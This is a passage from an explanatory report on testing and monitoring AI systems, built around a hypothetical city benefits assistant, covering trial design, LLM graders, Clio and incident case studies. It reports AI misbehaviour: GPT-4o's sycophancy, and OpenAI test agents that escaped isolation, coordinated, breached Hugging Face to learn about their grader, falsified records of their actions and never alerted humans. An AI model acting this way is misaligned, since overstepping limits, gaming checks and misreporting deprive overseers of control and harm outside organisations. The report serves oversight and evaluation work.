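Residents may also believe an assistant that is wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, asked people to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. They randomly assigned each person to talk with a human persuader, an AI model arguing for the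 policy, or a model discussing something unrelated.

In the first experiment, elite debaters moved people 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and AI models moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters had researched the issues for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI model raised it by about 21 pence.

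The models' advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the models to the length and speed of the debaters' messages. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for restricted ones. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. People were nearly as likely to suspect an accurate persuader of making things up as an inaccurate one. A long reply full of wrong benefit rules might therefore convince a resident as easily as a correct one.

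In the Oxford trial, by contrast, people often failed to take up a model's correct suggestions. This may be because the medical models usually offered several conclusions and left the choice to the user, while the persuaders argued for one. A benefits assistant that gives one clear answer may therefore have more influence than one that lists options, so its errors could do more harm.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. The models were instructed to persuade, so the experiments measure what they can do when told to, not how often an ordinary assistant pushes people towards a view.

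### A trial of the benefits assistant

Suppose the city recruits 3,000 residents who contact the benefits office about housing benefit. Half of them, chosen by lottery, can use the assistant as well as the usual website and telephone line, while the rest have only the usual services. The main outcome is whether each resident is receiving the correct amount 90 days later, which for some is zero. Caseworkers who don't know which group a resident is in work out the correct amount from an interview and the office's records. They have to assess residents who never applied too, because an eligible person whom the assistant discouraged from claiming would not appear in the records.

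The city should compare everyone who was offered the assistant with everyone who wasn't, even though some people in the first group will never open it. Counting only the people who used it would undo the lottery's random assignment, since they may be more organised or more desperate than the rest.

A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group:

> n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average success rate and d is the difference that the city wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting. To detect an increase from 60 to 65 per cent in the share of residents receiving the correct amount, the city would need about 1,500 people per group.

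A third group could test a version of the assistant that always asks follow-up questions. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) has a similar design. Its three groups used the same screens in Google's health app, and only the AI agent's written instructions differed, so any difference in outcomes beyond chance must come from the instructions.

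### When participants affect one another

This analysis assumes that a resident's outcome depends only on which group she is in. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference. In a mild case, a resident who has the assistant might pass its advice to a neighbour who doesn't, which makes the groups more alike and hides part of the effect.

The appeals office from the earlier example is a worse case. It could decide 3,000 appeals a month and normally received 1,500 from 10,000 refused residents. Suppose a large trial gives half of all residents an assistant that writes appeals. If every refused resident in that half appeals, the office receives 5,000 appeals from them and 750 from the others, and its backlog grows by 2,750 a month. Both groups wait in the same queue, so the trial shows no difference in waiting times, although the assistant makes everyone wait longer. The assistant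 may even look like a success, because more people in the group that has it win appeals.

The city could measure the effect on the queue by randomising whole districts, if each had its own appeals office. But residents of one district share an office and a local economy, so their outcomes are correlated, and the correction for clustered tests applies here too. With 1,000 residents per district and a correlation of only 0.01, each district provides about as much information as 91 independent people. The city would need about 33 districts to match its trial of 3,000 individuals, and few cities have 33 appeals offices. It could instead switch the assistant on and off in alternate months, but a backlog from one month would carry over into the next.

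### Slow results and rare harms

Bean and colleagues published their results in February 2026, 16 months after they finished collecting data. Much of that delay was avoidable. Hackenburg and colleagues finished their last experiment in May 2026 and released the results in June. Even so, OpenAI had released a new flagship model by September. The city's claim is valid for three months, but its trial needs 90 days just to observe the outcome, so the claim would expire about when the result arrived.

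An old trial still has some value, because people change more slowly than models do. Residents will probably still leave out details that they don't know are important. How much this matters depends on the model, but developers can't assume that an improved model has solved this problem.

An ordinary trial is too small to detect rare harms. If 1 in 10,000 eligible residents wrongly gave up a claim under the usual services and 2 in 10,000 did so with the assistant, the city would need about 240,000 people per group to detect the increase reliably. Effects on institutions also need large trials, for the reasons given in the appeals example. There is little evidence from routine services, even in medicine. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found only four studies, and all the tools in them used fixed rules or decision trees rather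 than machine learning.

### Releasing the assistant by lottery

The city could run a much larger trial by randomising the staged release it would need anyway. It could choose at random the order in which districts, or individual residents, get the assistant, rather than starting with a convenient district. Those still waiting would be the comparison group. When the developer updates the model, the city could give the new version to a random tenth of users and compare their quick outcomes with other users', such as whether they have to contact the office again about the same question. This could catch a bad update within days, but it wouldn't replace the 90-day outcome.

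A statement from the Oxford Internet Institute, where several of the Oxford researchers work, compares user testing of AI to clinical trials of new medicines. Patients usually consent to such trials, but someone who needs help with the rent can't easily refuse to deal with the benefits office. A randomised release would therefore need safeguards. The city should be unsure whether the assistant is better than the existing service, and should keep that service open to everyone. It should tell residents about the trial, let them opt out, and have an independent ethics board approve the plan and the conditions for stopping early. It should also repay anyone who loses money because of wrong advice, and send people facing eviction straight to a caseworker.

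Some residents will still object to a lottery deciding who gets help. But an ordinary staged release also makes some people wait and exposes others to an untested system, and the city learns less from it. If the city can't serve everyone at once, a lottery is at least as fair as starting with whichever district is easiest. The more clearly the results show that the assistant helps, the harder it is to justify making anyone wait, but once everyone has it, the city no longer has a comparison group.

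## Monitoring systems in use

Once every resident can use the benefits assistant, the city has no comparison group, but it has records of a million real conversations a month. These records show how residents use the current assistant under the current benefit rules, which no test before release can do. Monitoring them works well for finding problems that recur across many conversations. It works much less well for measuring rare failures, because the language model that labels the conversations may raise ten false alarms for every failure. It also misses some of the worst harms, which never appear in a conversation.

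### What practitioners find missing

The EU's AI Act will require providers to monitor high-risk systems, but there is little agreement on how. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) surveyed the problems on behalf of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which published their report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, as NIST AI 800-4. They held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. They reported over 250 attendees, although their figures for the three workshops add up to 216. They sorted their findings into six categories of monitoring.

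| Category | Question | Example for the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Replies that give the wrong income limit |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Hours when the search tool was down |
| Human factors | How do people and the system interact? | Residents who take "you may qualify" as a promise |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Hidden instructions from a claims company's agent |
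| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Questions about immigration status |
| Large-scale impacts | What are its wider effects? | The length of the appeals queue |

Human factors received more attention at the workshop than in the papers, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected them. One gap is research on feedback loops between people and AI systems. A participant asked how to document changes in users' behaviour as they get used to a system, as when residents pass on phrasings that work.

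The main barrier under security is deception, since a system may behave differently when it detects monitoring. This matters less if the monitoring never stops, because the agent is still behaving well, even if only because it expects someone to read the log. Actions that the log doesn't record are a bigger concern for the city.

Participants also complained that the people who need data often don't have it. Rao and colleagues collected opinions and didn't measure how common each problem is, so their work is more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a guide to what matters most. Their literature search ended in June 2025.

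### From a log to an alarm

For each conversation, the city should store the messages, the assistant's searches and their results, and the version numbers of the model, the instructions and the benefit rules. Without the version numbers, nobody could tell whether a wrong income limit came from a new model or an old rule. If the assistant can update claims, the log also has to record those updates, because OpenAI's sabotage tests showed that agents can more easily evade a monitor that reads only their reasoning.

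To estimate a failure rate, the city needs a random sample of these logs. Complaints are a poor substitute, because a resident who wrongly believes she doesn't qualify has no reason to complain. The city can also sample more conversations on risky topics to look for new problems, as long as it weights them properly when it calculates the overall rate.

A grader then labels each conversation against a written definition of failure. This step can fail badly. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand, using conversations generated by a script. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in one batch of 100 conversations, but the automatic quality check flagged none of the conversations. The defects it missed often depended on several turns, such as the agent failing to place an order after the customer had confirmed it.

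In a set of 220 conversations, the grader wrote 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or the order confirmation. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it lowered the brand voice score in 113 of those cases. The quality check didn't use these scores anyway, because its designers had connected it only to crashes and a few fixed rules. This is a small company's account of its own product, and the mistake may be unusual. The city could easily check for the same mistake by planting a failure in the logs and seeing whether anyone gets an alarm.

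The people who receive an alarm also need the power to act on it. City staff can switch off a broken search tool or send all questions about irregular income to caseworkers, but only the developer can retrain the model, and only the benefits office can repay a resident. Someone needs the authority to switch off a broken tool at a weekend without calling a meeting, because it can mislead thousands of people in an afternoon.

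### Why most flags are false

Suppose 10 in every 100,000 conversations contain a failure, which is the city's limit. The grader catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of good conversations. It will flag 9 of the 10 failures, but also about 100 of the 99,990 good conversations. Only 9 of the 109 flagged conversations, or about one in twelve, contain a failure.

The city can correct for this if it knows the grader's error rates. Let θ be the true failure rate, p the share of conversations flagged, s the share of failures caught and f the false-alarm rate. The flags are a mixture of real and false ones:

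> p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives:

> θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models used as graders. With the numbers above, it gives (0.00109 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or 10 failures per 100,000.

The formula subtracts the false-alarm rate f from a flag rate that is barely larger, so a tiny error in f can make the result badly wrong. An error in s matters much less because it only scales the result. The table shows what the city would conclude from the same 109 flags if it assumed slightly different error rates.

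| Assumed share of failures caught | Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10% | 10 |
| 80% | 0.10% | 11 |
| 90% | 0.09% | 21 |
| 90% | 0.11% | −1 |

The estimate in the last row is negative, which is impossible. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that this happens whenever the flag rate is below the false-alarm rate.

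The city is unlikely to know f this precisely. If caseworkers checked 10,000 good conversations and found that the grader had flagged 10, the 95 per cent interval for f would run from about 0.05 to 0.18 per cent. The true failure rate could be anything from zero to nearly 70 per 100,000, almost seven times the limit. To know f to within 0.01 percentage points, they would have to check about 380,000 conversations. They could support the limit without a grader by reading 30,000 conversations and finding no failures.

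*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also considers an estimator called PPI++, which starts from the failure rate that people find in a random sample and adjusts it if the grader flags more or fewer conversations in that sample than elsewhere. This avoids dividing by s − f, which makes the Rogan–Gladen estimate unstable when the grader is poor. But with the numbers in this example, PPI++ would reduce the amount people need to read for a given precision by only about 7 per cent.

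The flags are more useful as a list of conversations for a caseworker to review. In a month of one million conversations, the grader would flag about 1,090, which a caseworker could read in about 91 hours. The caseworker would confirm about 90 failures, and the false alarms would take time to read but would not distort the count. The city would then know that there were at least 90 failures and could correct those.

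It would still need to know how many failures the grader had missed. It could estimate this by planting a few hundred transcripts with known failures and counting how many the grader catches. Planted failures are probably more obvious than real ones, so this test is likely to overestimate how many real failures the grader catches.

### Looking for patterns with Clio

A grader only counts failures that somebody has already defined. Anthropic's tool Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe, looks for patterns nobody has thought of, without requiring staff to read the conversations. It works in five steps:

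1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers and groups similar ones together.
3. The software discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a description for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. A model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

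Analysts can then browse the groups on a map. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 19,476 invented conversations, it assigned 94 per cent to the right category; guessing would have got 5 per cent right. They audited its results for 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the city could analyse a month's conversations for about $490.

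Clio's main advantage is that it can reveal behaviour that looks harmless in any single conversation. It found a large group of conversations from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None broke Anthropic's rules individually, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic banned them. The city could use the same method to notice thousands of similar appeals from claims companies' agents before the appeals office fell behind.

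The tool can also show where a grader goes wrong. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a second model's ratings of the same conversations. The classifiers wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and people playing Dungeons & Dragons, and they often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation. The city might find it easier to fix a group of false alarms like these than to measure the grader's overall error rate.

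However, Clio can't find a problem that occurs only once, because a single case, such as one resident in despair over a debt, wouldn't form a group. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

### Large studies of real use

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to study 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe.

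A severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In some, Claude told people they were right about elaborate plots against them. Of all conversations, 0.048 per cent showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018 per cent showed signs that the user had acted in ways that didn't reflect their values. For example, some people sent messages Claude had written for them and then regretted it.

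These figures are less precise than they look. The grader was within one level of a human's rating more than 95 per cent of the time, but this standard counts it as agreement when the grader calls a moderate case severe. If the grader wrongly labelled just 0.05 per cent of all conversations as severe, about two thirds of the severe cases would be false. The published interval of 0.045 to 0.052 for the 0.048 per cent figure reflects only the size of the sample. Other errors make the figures too low, because the screening lost about a tenth of the relevant conversations and many people who act on bad advice never come back to mention it. Sharma and colleagues say that the study shouldn't be read as a precise measurement.

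The comparison between topics is more convincing. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Grader error might explain some of this gap, but probably not all. A benefits assistant's conversations about debt and eviction may be more like those about relationships and lifestyle. In a separate set of conversations, users rated those with a moderate or severe risk more favourably than average, which is another reason for the city to distrust satisfaction scores.

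Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* applied the same kind of analysis to millions of interactions with agents, including its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, the longest periods of unsupervised work grew sharply, to more than 40 minutes. Experienced users more often let the agent act without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often. An operator that counted only approvals would conclude that these users had stopped supervising the agent, when they may have only changed how they supervise it. Interruptions don't prove good supervision either, because the log doesn't record which mistakes the user missed.

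A developer can monitor agents most closely inside its own company, where it controls the tools and the logs. For example, OpenAI's monitoring of its employees' coding agents confirmed its replay forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring internal use can therefore reveal problems in real work, not just in tests. But how OpenAI's employees use a model is a poor guide to how a benefits claimant or a fraudster would use it.

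### Detecting drift

Drift is a change over time in how a system behaves or how people use it. Sharma and colleagues looked for it in more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The rate of moderate or severe risk rose, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, but the rise took several months, so the new models can't fully explain it. Risky topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to reveal that they were vulnerable, or more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations. Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate these causes.

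The city could avoid some of this confusion by tracking the assistant separately from the questions people and their agents ask it. Every night, it could ask the assistant the same few hundred questions. If the answers get worse while the rules stay the same, something in the assistant has changed. If only the mix of topics in real conversations changes, the residents or their agents have changed. The city would also have to keep the grader the same. Even then, a new model's replies may cause more false alarms than the old one's, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* allows the old error rates to be reused only if they are assumed to be the same for both models.

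Rao and colleagues report that practitioners also lack agreed baselines and thresholds for deciding when a change is large enough to act on. Simple arithmetic can help set them. Suppose the assistant's failures double from 100 to 200 a month. Flags would rise from about 254 to 275 a week, but the number normally varies by about 16 either way, so nobody would notice. If caseworkers read the flags, they would see confirmed failures rise from about 21 to 42 a week. That number normally varies by only about 5, so the city could raise the alarm within a week.

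This works only for large groups of users. If 2 per cent of conversations are in one minority language, and failures are as common in that language as in others, caseworkers would confirm about two failures a month in it before the change and four afterwards. It could take many months to distinguish that increase from chance. The city would do better to run its nightly questions in that language too.

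### What logs cannot show

Even a perfect grader could assess only the conversation. If the assistant wrongly tells a resident that she doesn't qualify, she may thank it and leave, and the harm begins later, when she can't pay the rent. Privacy rules also limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations, so they couldn't follow someone who came back every night. The assistant's memory would make this gap more serious, because an error from Monday could affect Friday's advice.

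Logs also contain little information about people who never used the system. When the assistant tells a landlord about a tenant's housing benefit, the transcript may show a polite exchange with a satisfied user, and the tenant isn't there to object. The people waiting in the appeals queue aren't in the conversation either. In a paper that Rao and colleagues quote, Paeth and colleagues ask how incident reports could capture a harm spread over thousands of people that may be invisible in each case.

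Finally, monitoring does not cover every conversation. Tamkin and colleagues excluded all business customers from their published results, including organisations that build software on Claude. Anthropic runs Clio on some of that software's traffic for safety investigations, but not on traffic from certain customers whose contracts forbid it to keep data. A city that signed such a contract to protect its residents would also prevent the developer from noticing a fault that affected several cities at once. A developer that releases a model's weights for anyone to download may see nothing of how people use the model.

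The city can fill some of these gaps with its own records. It could randomly sample residents who were told by the assistant that they didn't qualify, and check whether the benefits office later paid them. Many won't have applied, so caseworkers would have to phone some of them and work out what they were owed. This is slow, but it measures the error that matters most to residents without depending on a grader.

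### Privacy and outside scrutiny

Without access to the logs, outsiders have to trust a developer or a city to report its own failures. But residents have equally good reason to object to sharing them, because a conversation about benefits may mention an illness, a violent partner or someone's immigration status, which another government agency might want to know. Rao and colleagues quote a warning that companies can't always legally share logs containing personal data without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing.

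Publishing summaries like Clio's is one way to inform outsiders while protecting privacy. But Clio protects privacy by discarding small groups of conversations, which can include the rare and serious cases that an outsider would most want to see. The protection is also uncertain. Tamkin and colleagues tested it but couldn't easily give a mathematical guarantee, because the results are written descriptions. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from such results. For example, requiring at least 50 conversations in a group doesn't protect a person's conversation if an attacker can supply the other 49.

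Anthropic also uses Clio with fewer protections when it investigates abuse. In these investigations, the company keeps the small groups, skips the final privacy check, and can trace the results back to individual accounts. Only a few authorised employees may see the results. The reduced protections are hard to avoid, since the company has to identify spammers to ban them, but they mean users have to trust the company's access rules as well as the tool's design.

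Deleting logs quickly protects people's privacy better but makes drift harder to detect. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to study trends in conversations that users had chosen to rate, which aren't typical of all conversations. The city could reduce this problem by deleting the text after three months and keeping only weekly counts of topics, flags and confirmed failures.

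Counts are also much easier to share safely than text. The city could use differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the published number would be almost the same with or without any one person's data. If each resident can change the total by at most one, raising or lowering it randomly by one or two gives strong protection, and a count of 90 failures is still useful. Outsiders could check the definitions behind the count. Sharma and colleagues published the instructions they gave their graders, so another company can run the same study on its own users.

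None of this shows that the caseworkers labelled the conversations correctly. An outsider has to read some of the conversations to check that. The city could let an independent reader choose a few hundred at random and read them on the city's premises, with names removed and under a duty of confidentiality. Even without names, details such as a resident's five children and the week she lost her job could identify her, and the reader often needs those details to judge whether the assistant's answer was right.

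## What incidents reveal about earlier assurances

After an incident, investigators can re-examine the evidence people relied on beforehand and ask why it gave no warning. Doctors learn from single patients in a similar way, by publishing case reports. For each incident, it helps to ask what evidence existed, which kind missed the problem, how the problem was found, how long disclosure took and what changed.

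OpenAI had warnings in the two best-documented AI incidents. In April 2025, it trusted good test scores and user ratings over the doubts of its own testers. In July 2026, it discovered that agents had taken over part of their test environment. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses the agents had used and restarted the tests, and within days agents broke into another company.

### An update that users liked

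On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules discourage it.

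The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. If people tend to reward agreeable answers, training on their ratings makes a model more agreeable, and a trial based on what users like then scores that model well instead of catching the problem. OpenAI also suspects that the problem came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

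OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of the release, partly through user feedback. It changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night, began restoring the old version on the Monday, and published a full explanation on 2 May. The blogger Simon Willison had found the company's first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025). OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the measurements look good. It didn't report how often the model gave sycophantic replies before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was.

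### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the internet. The main assurance was therefore about the environment rather than how the agents would behave if they got out.

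The table follows the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission; a team notices around this time | None reported |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents exchanging messages through a shared service | Lets the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have gained administrator control of the service | Takes it offline, repairs the known weaknesses, resumes tests on 7 July |
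| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board | None reported |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None; OpenAI is unaware |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack | Asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert reveals agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems | Stops the tests, makes the connection on 20 July and goes public on 21 July |

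Hugging Face had already reported the unknown attacker to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these events could have prompted an earlier response.

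The repairs in early July were evidence that the agents could no longer use certain routes, but not that they would stop looking for others. Other staff had seen the messages between agents, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand why the messages mattered. OpenAI monitored some models' chains of thought, but it had concentrated on its employees' coding agents rather than on research tests like this one.

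OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI expanded this monitoring after studying the incident and doesn't report how often it raises false alarms.

### What the agents did together

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of those 700 ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

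Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for other ways to pass. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Because the agents thought a grader would read their transcripts and reject any cheating, they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the grader worked, but OpenAI hadn't set one up.

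The agents influenced one another by sharing discoveries and handing out work. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received assignments that originated with a single coordinator. Some agents persuaded others to give up their chance of passing so that the group could learn something. Agents could also restrain one another. When one proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea.

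METR had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven cited getting information about the scoring or access to it, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, the group's influence came more from supplying methods and a target than from agents' desire to help it.

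The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the activity malicious and refused to take part. But ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried.

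METR also found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false records of the agents' own actions. All the examples it found were small trials, though it might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs or different runs. The discrepancy matters because monitoring depends on accurate logs, so the city should keep its own log where the benefits assistant can't change it.

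OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It is extending chain-of-thought monitoring to research tests, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff who receive a serious alert can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The new rule requires staff to show that it is safe to continue, whereas on 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

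### The Medicare portal and other tests

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it 84 days later. Such a delay can include the time a company takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to tell anyone, but the 84-day total doesn't show how long each took. After the Hugging Face break-in began, OpenAI took nine days to recognise the agents as its own and one more to go public. Better monitoring would help companies notice incidents sooner, and a legal deadline would shorten the time they then take to disclose them.

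The city could find itself in Medicare's position, with somebody else's agent reaching its benefit records. However closely the city monitored its own assistant, that monitoring would not reveal the breach. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, so the defences of the organisations that agents attack also provide evidence about AI systems. The city would need to know about a breach before it could work out which residents to warn.

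Anthropic, Meta and Google also had incidents in 2026 that involved misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. The disclosure came at least three months after the earliest test. Before putting an agent in a test environment, developers can easily catch some configuration errors by having an ordinary program try to reach the outside world from it. This check wouldn't have been enough at OpenAI, where agents found weaknesses that nobody knew about.

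### Misalignment or a failure of containment

Early accounts of the Hugging Face attack played down the agents' part in it. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the models were just completing a task and may not have considered their work cheating. The transcripts that METR later studied contradict the claim about cheating.

A better argument is that the attack was mainly a failure of containment. OpenAI had removed safeguards, set impossible tasks by mistake and let agents work far longer than its products allow. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that models in this test could be more than a hundred times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. On this view, we can learn little about released products from the incident. But OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate. If it was 1 in 20, for example, a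 hundredfold reduction would still leave 1 in 2,000.

As Großmann argues, harm alone doesn't show misalignment. Suppose a tester tells an agent to attack every machine in a simulated network, but has connected a real one by mistake. If nothing indicates that the machine is real, an agent that attacks it has done what the tester asked, and the fault lies with the tester. If the agent works out that the machine is real and carries on, its behaviour no longer matches what the tester intended. To tell whether the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google involved misalignment, an investigator would need the agents' instructions and transcripts of what they did.

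For the Hugging Face attack, both are available in part. The instructions limited agents to a specified weakness in a specified target, and many agents wrote that they were going beyond this. That is misalignment under the definition used here. Weak isolation explains how the agents got out, but it does not explain why they tried. OpenAI called the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that alignment failed as much as security did.

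OpenAI thinks training is part of the reason. When it reviewed old training runs, it found agents that had earned rewards by copying a hidden answer or by exploring systems outside their task, and the exploring became more common over one of the runs. If this is right, better isolation alone would not remove the tendency. The city couldn't rely on isolation anyway, because its assistant needs access to real records to be useful. The GPT-4o update is an even clearer case, because the model behaved in a way its developer's rules discouraged without any failure of containment.

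### What one case can establish

A single incident can disprove an absolute assurance, but not a claim about a rate. "The agents cannot reach the internet" became false as soon as one agent did, whereas the city's limit permits 100 failures a month.

Case reports can also show how causes combined. Impossible tasks, long working times, a shared service and a history of rewarded cheating all seem to have contributed to the Hugging Face attack, and a test that included only one of them might have found nothing. To learn which causes were necessary, an investigator would ideally rerun the test with one cause removed, but METR couldn't query the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

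No case report can show how common a failure is, however many numbers it contains. The 700 attackers were at most 3.5 per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, but about 58 per cent of those that used the message board. Of the 533 agents that had spent at least four hours on the board before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. All three figures come from the same event, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents would do something similar on other tasks.

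### What companies disclose

Counting incidents across companies doesn't solve this problem, because the public sees only some of them:

> reported incidents = uses × failure rate × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose two companies' AI systems are used equally often. The first company's system fails 10 times, and the company detects 8 of the failures and discloses them all. The second company's system fails 100 times, but the company detects only 10 of the failures and discloses 5. The second company will look safer, although its system fails ten times as often.

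Incident databases have these gaps too. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, relies mainly on news reports, so it is skewed towards failures that journalists can see and explain. Journalists can easily report on a chatbot that flatters users, but they will probably never hear about a resident who wrongly believes she isn't eligible for a benefit. Testers can still turn each entry into a scenario and check whether a new system fails in the same way.

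Reporting duties increase the share of incidents that companies disclose, but the American state laws mostly apply after harm has occurred. The events of 26 May and 27 June might not have been reportable, although other developers could have learned from them before July. NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation near misses from pilots and others since 1976. It warns against using them to estimate how often a problem occurs, because people choose what to report.

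A company that discloses an incident can still limit what outsiders examine. OpenAI restricted METR's investigation to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigation also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its response, or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI's explanation of the causes therefore still needs outside confirmation.

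OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, no redaction removed information important to its conclusions, and it praises OpenAI for sharing more data when asked. It admits that its judgement calls while drafting were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, whereas a full investigation could take weeks or months, as The Decoder reports. They had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

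Permanently embedded evaluators would at least not have to wait for an invitation. Airliner crash investigators are even more independent, because an official body decides what to examine and the manufacturer can't edit its findings. Governments could require something similar for serious AI incidents. Even without such a law, a developer could make its own reports more informative by stating how many runs it searched and how.

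## Safety cases and outside audits

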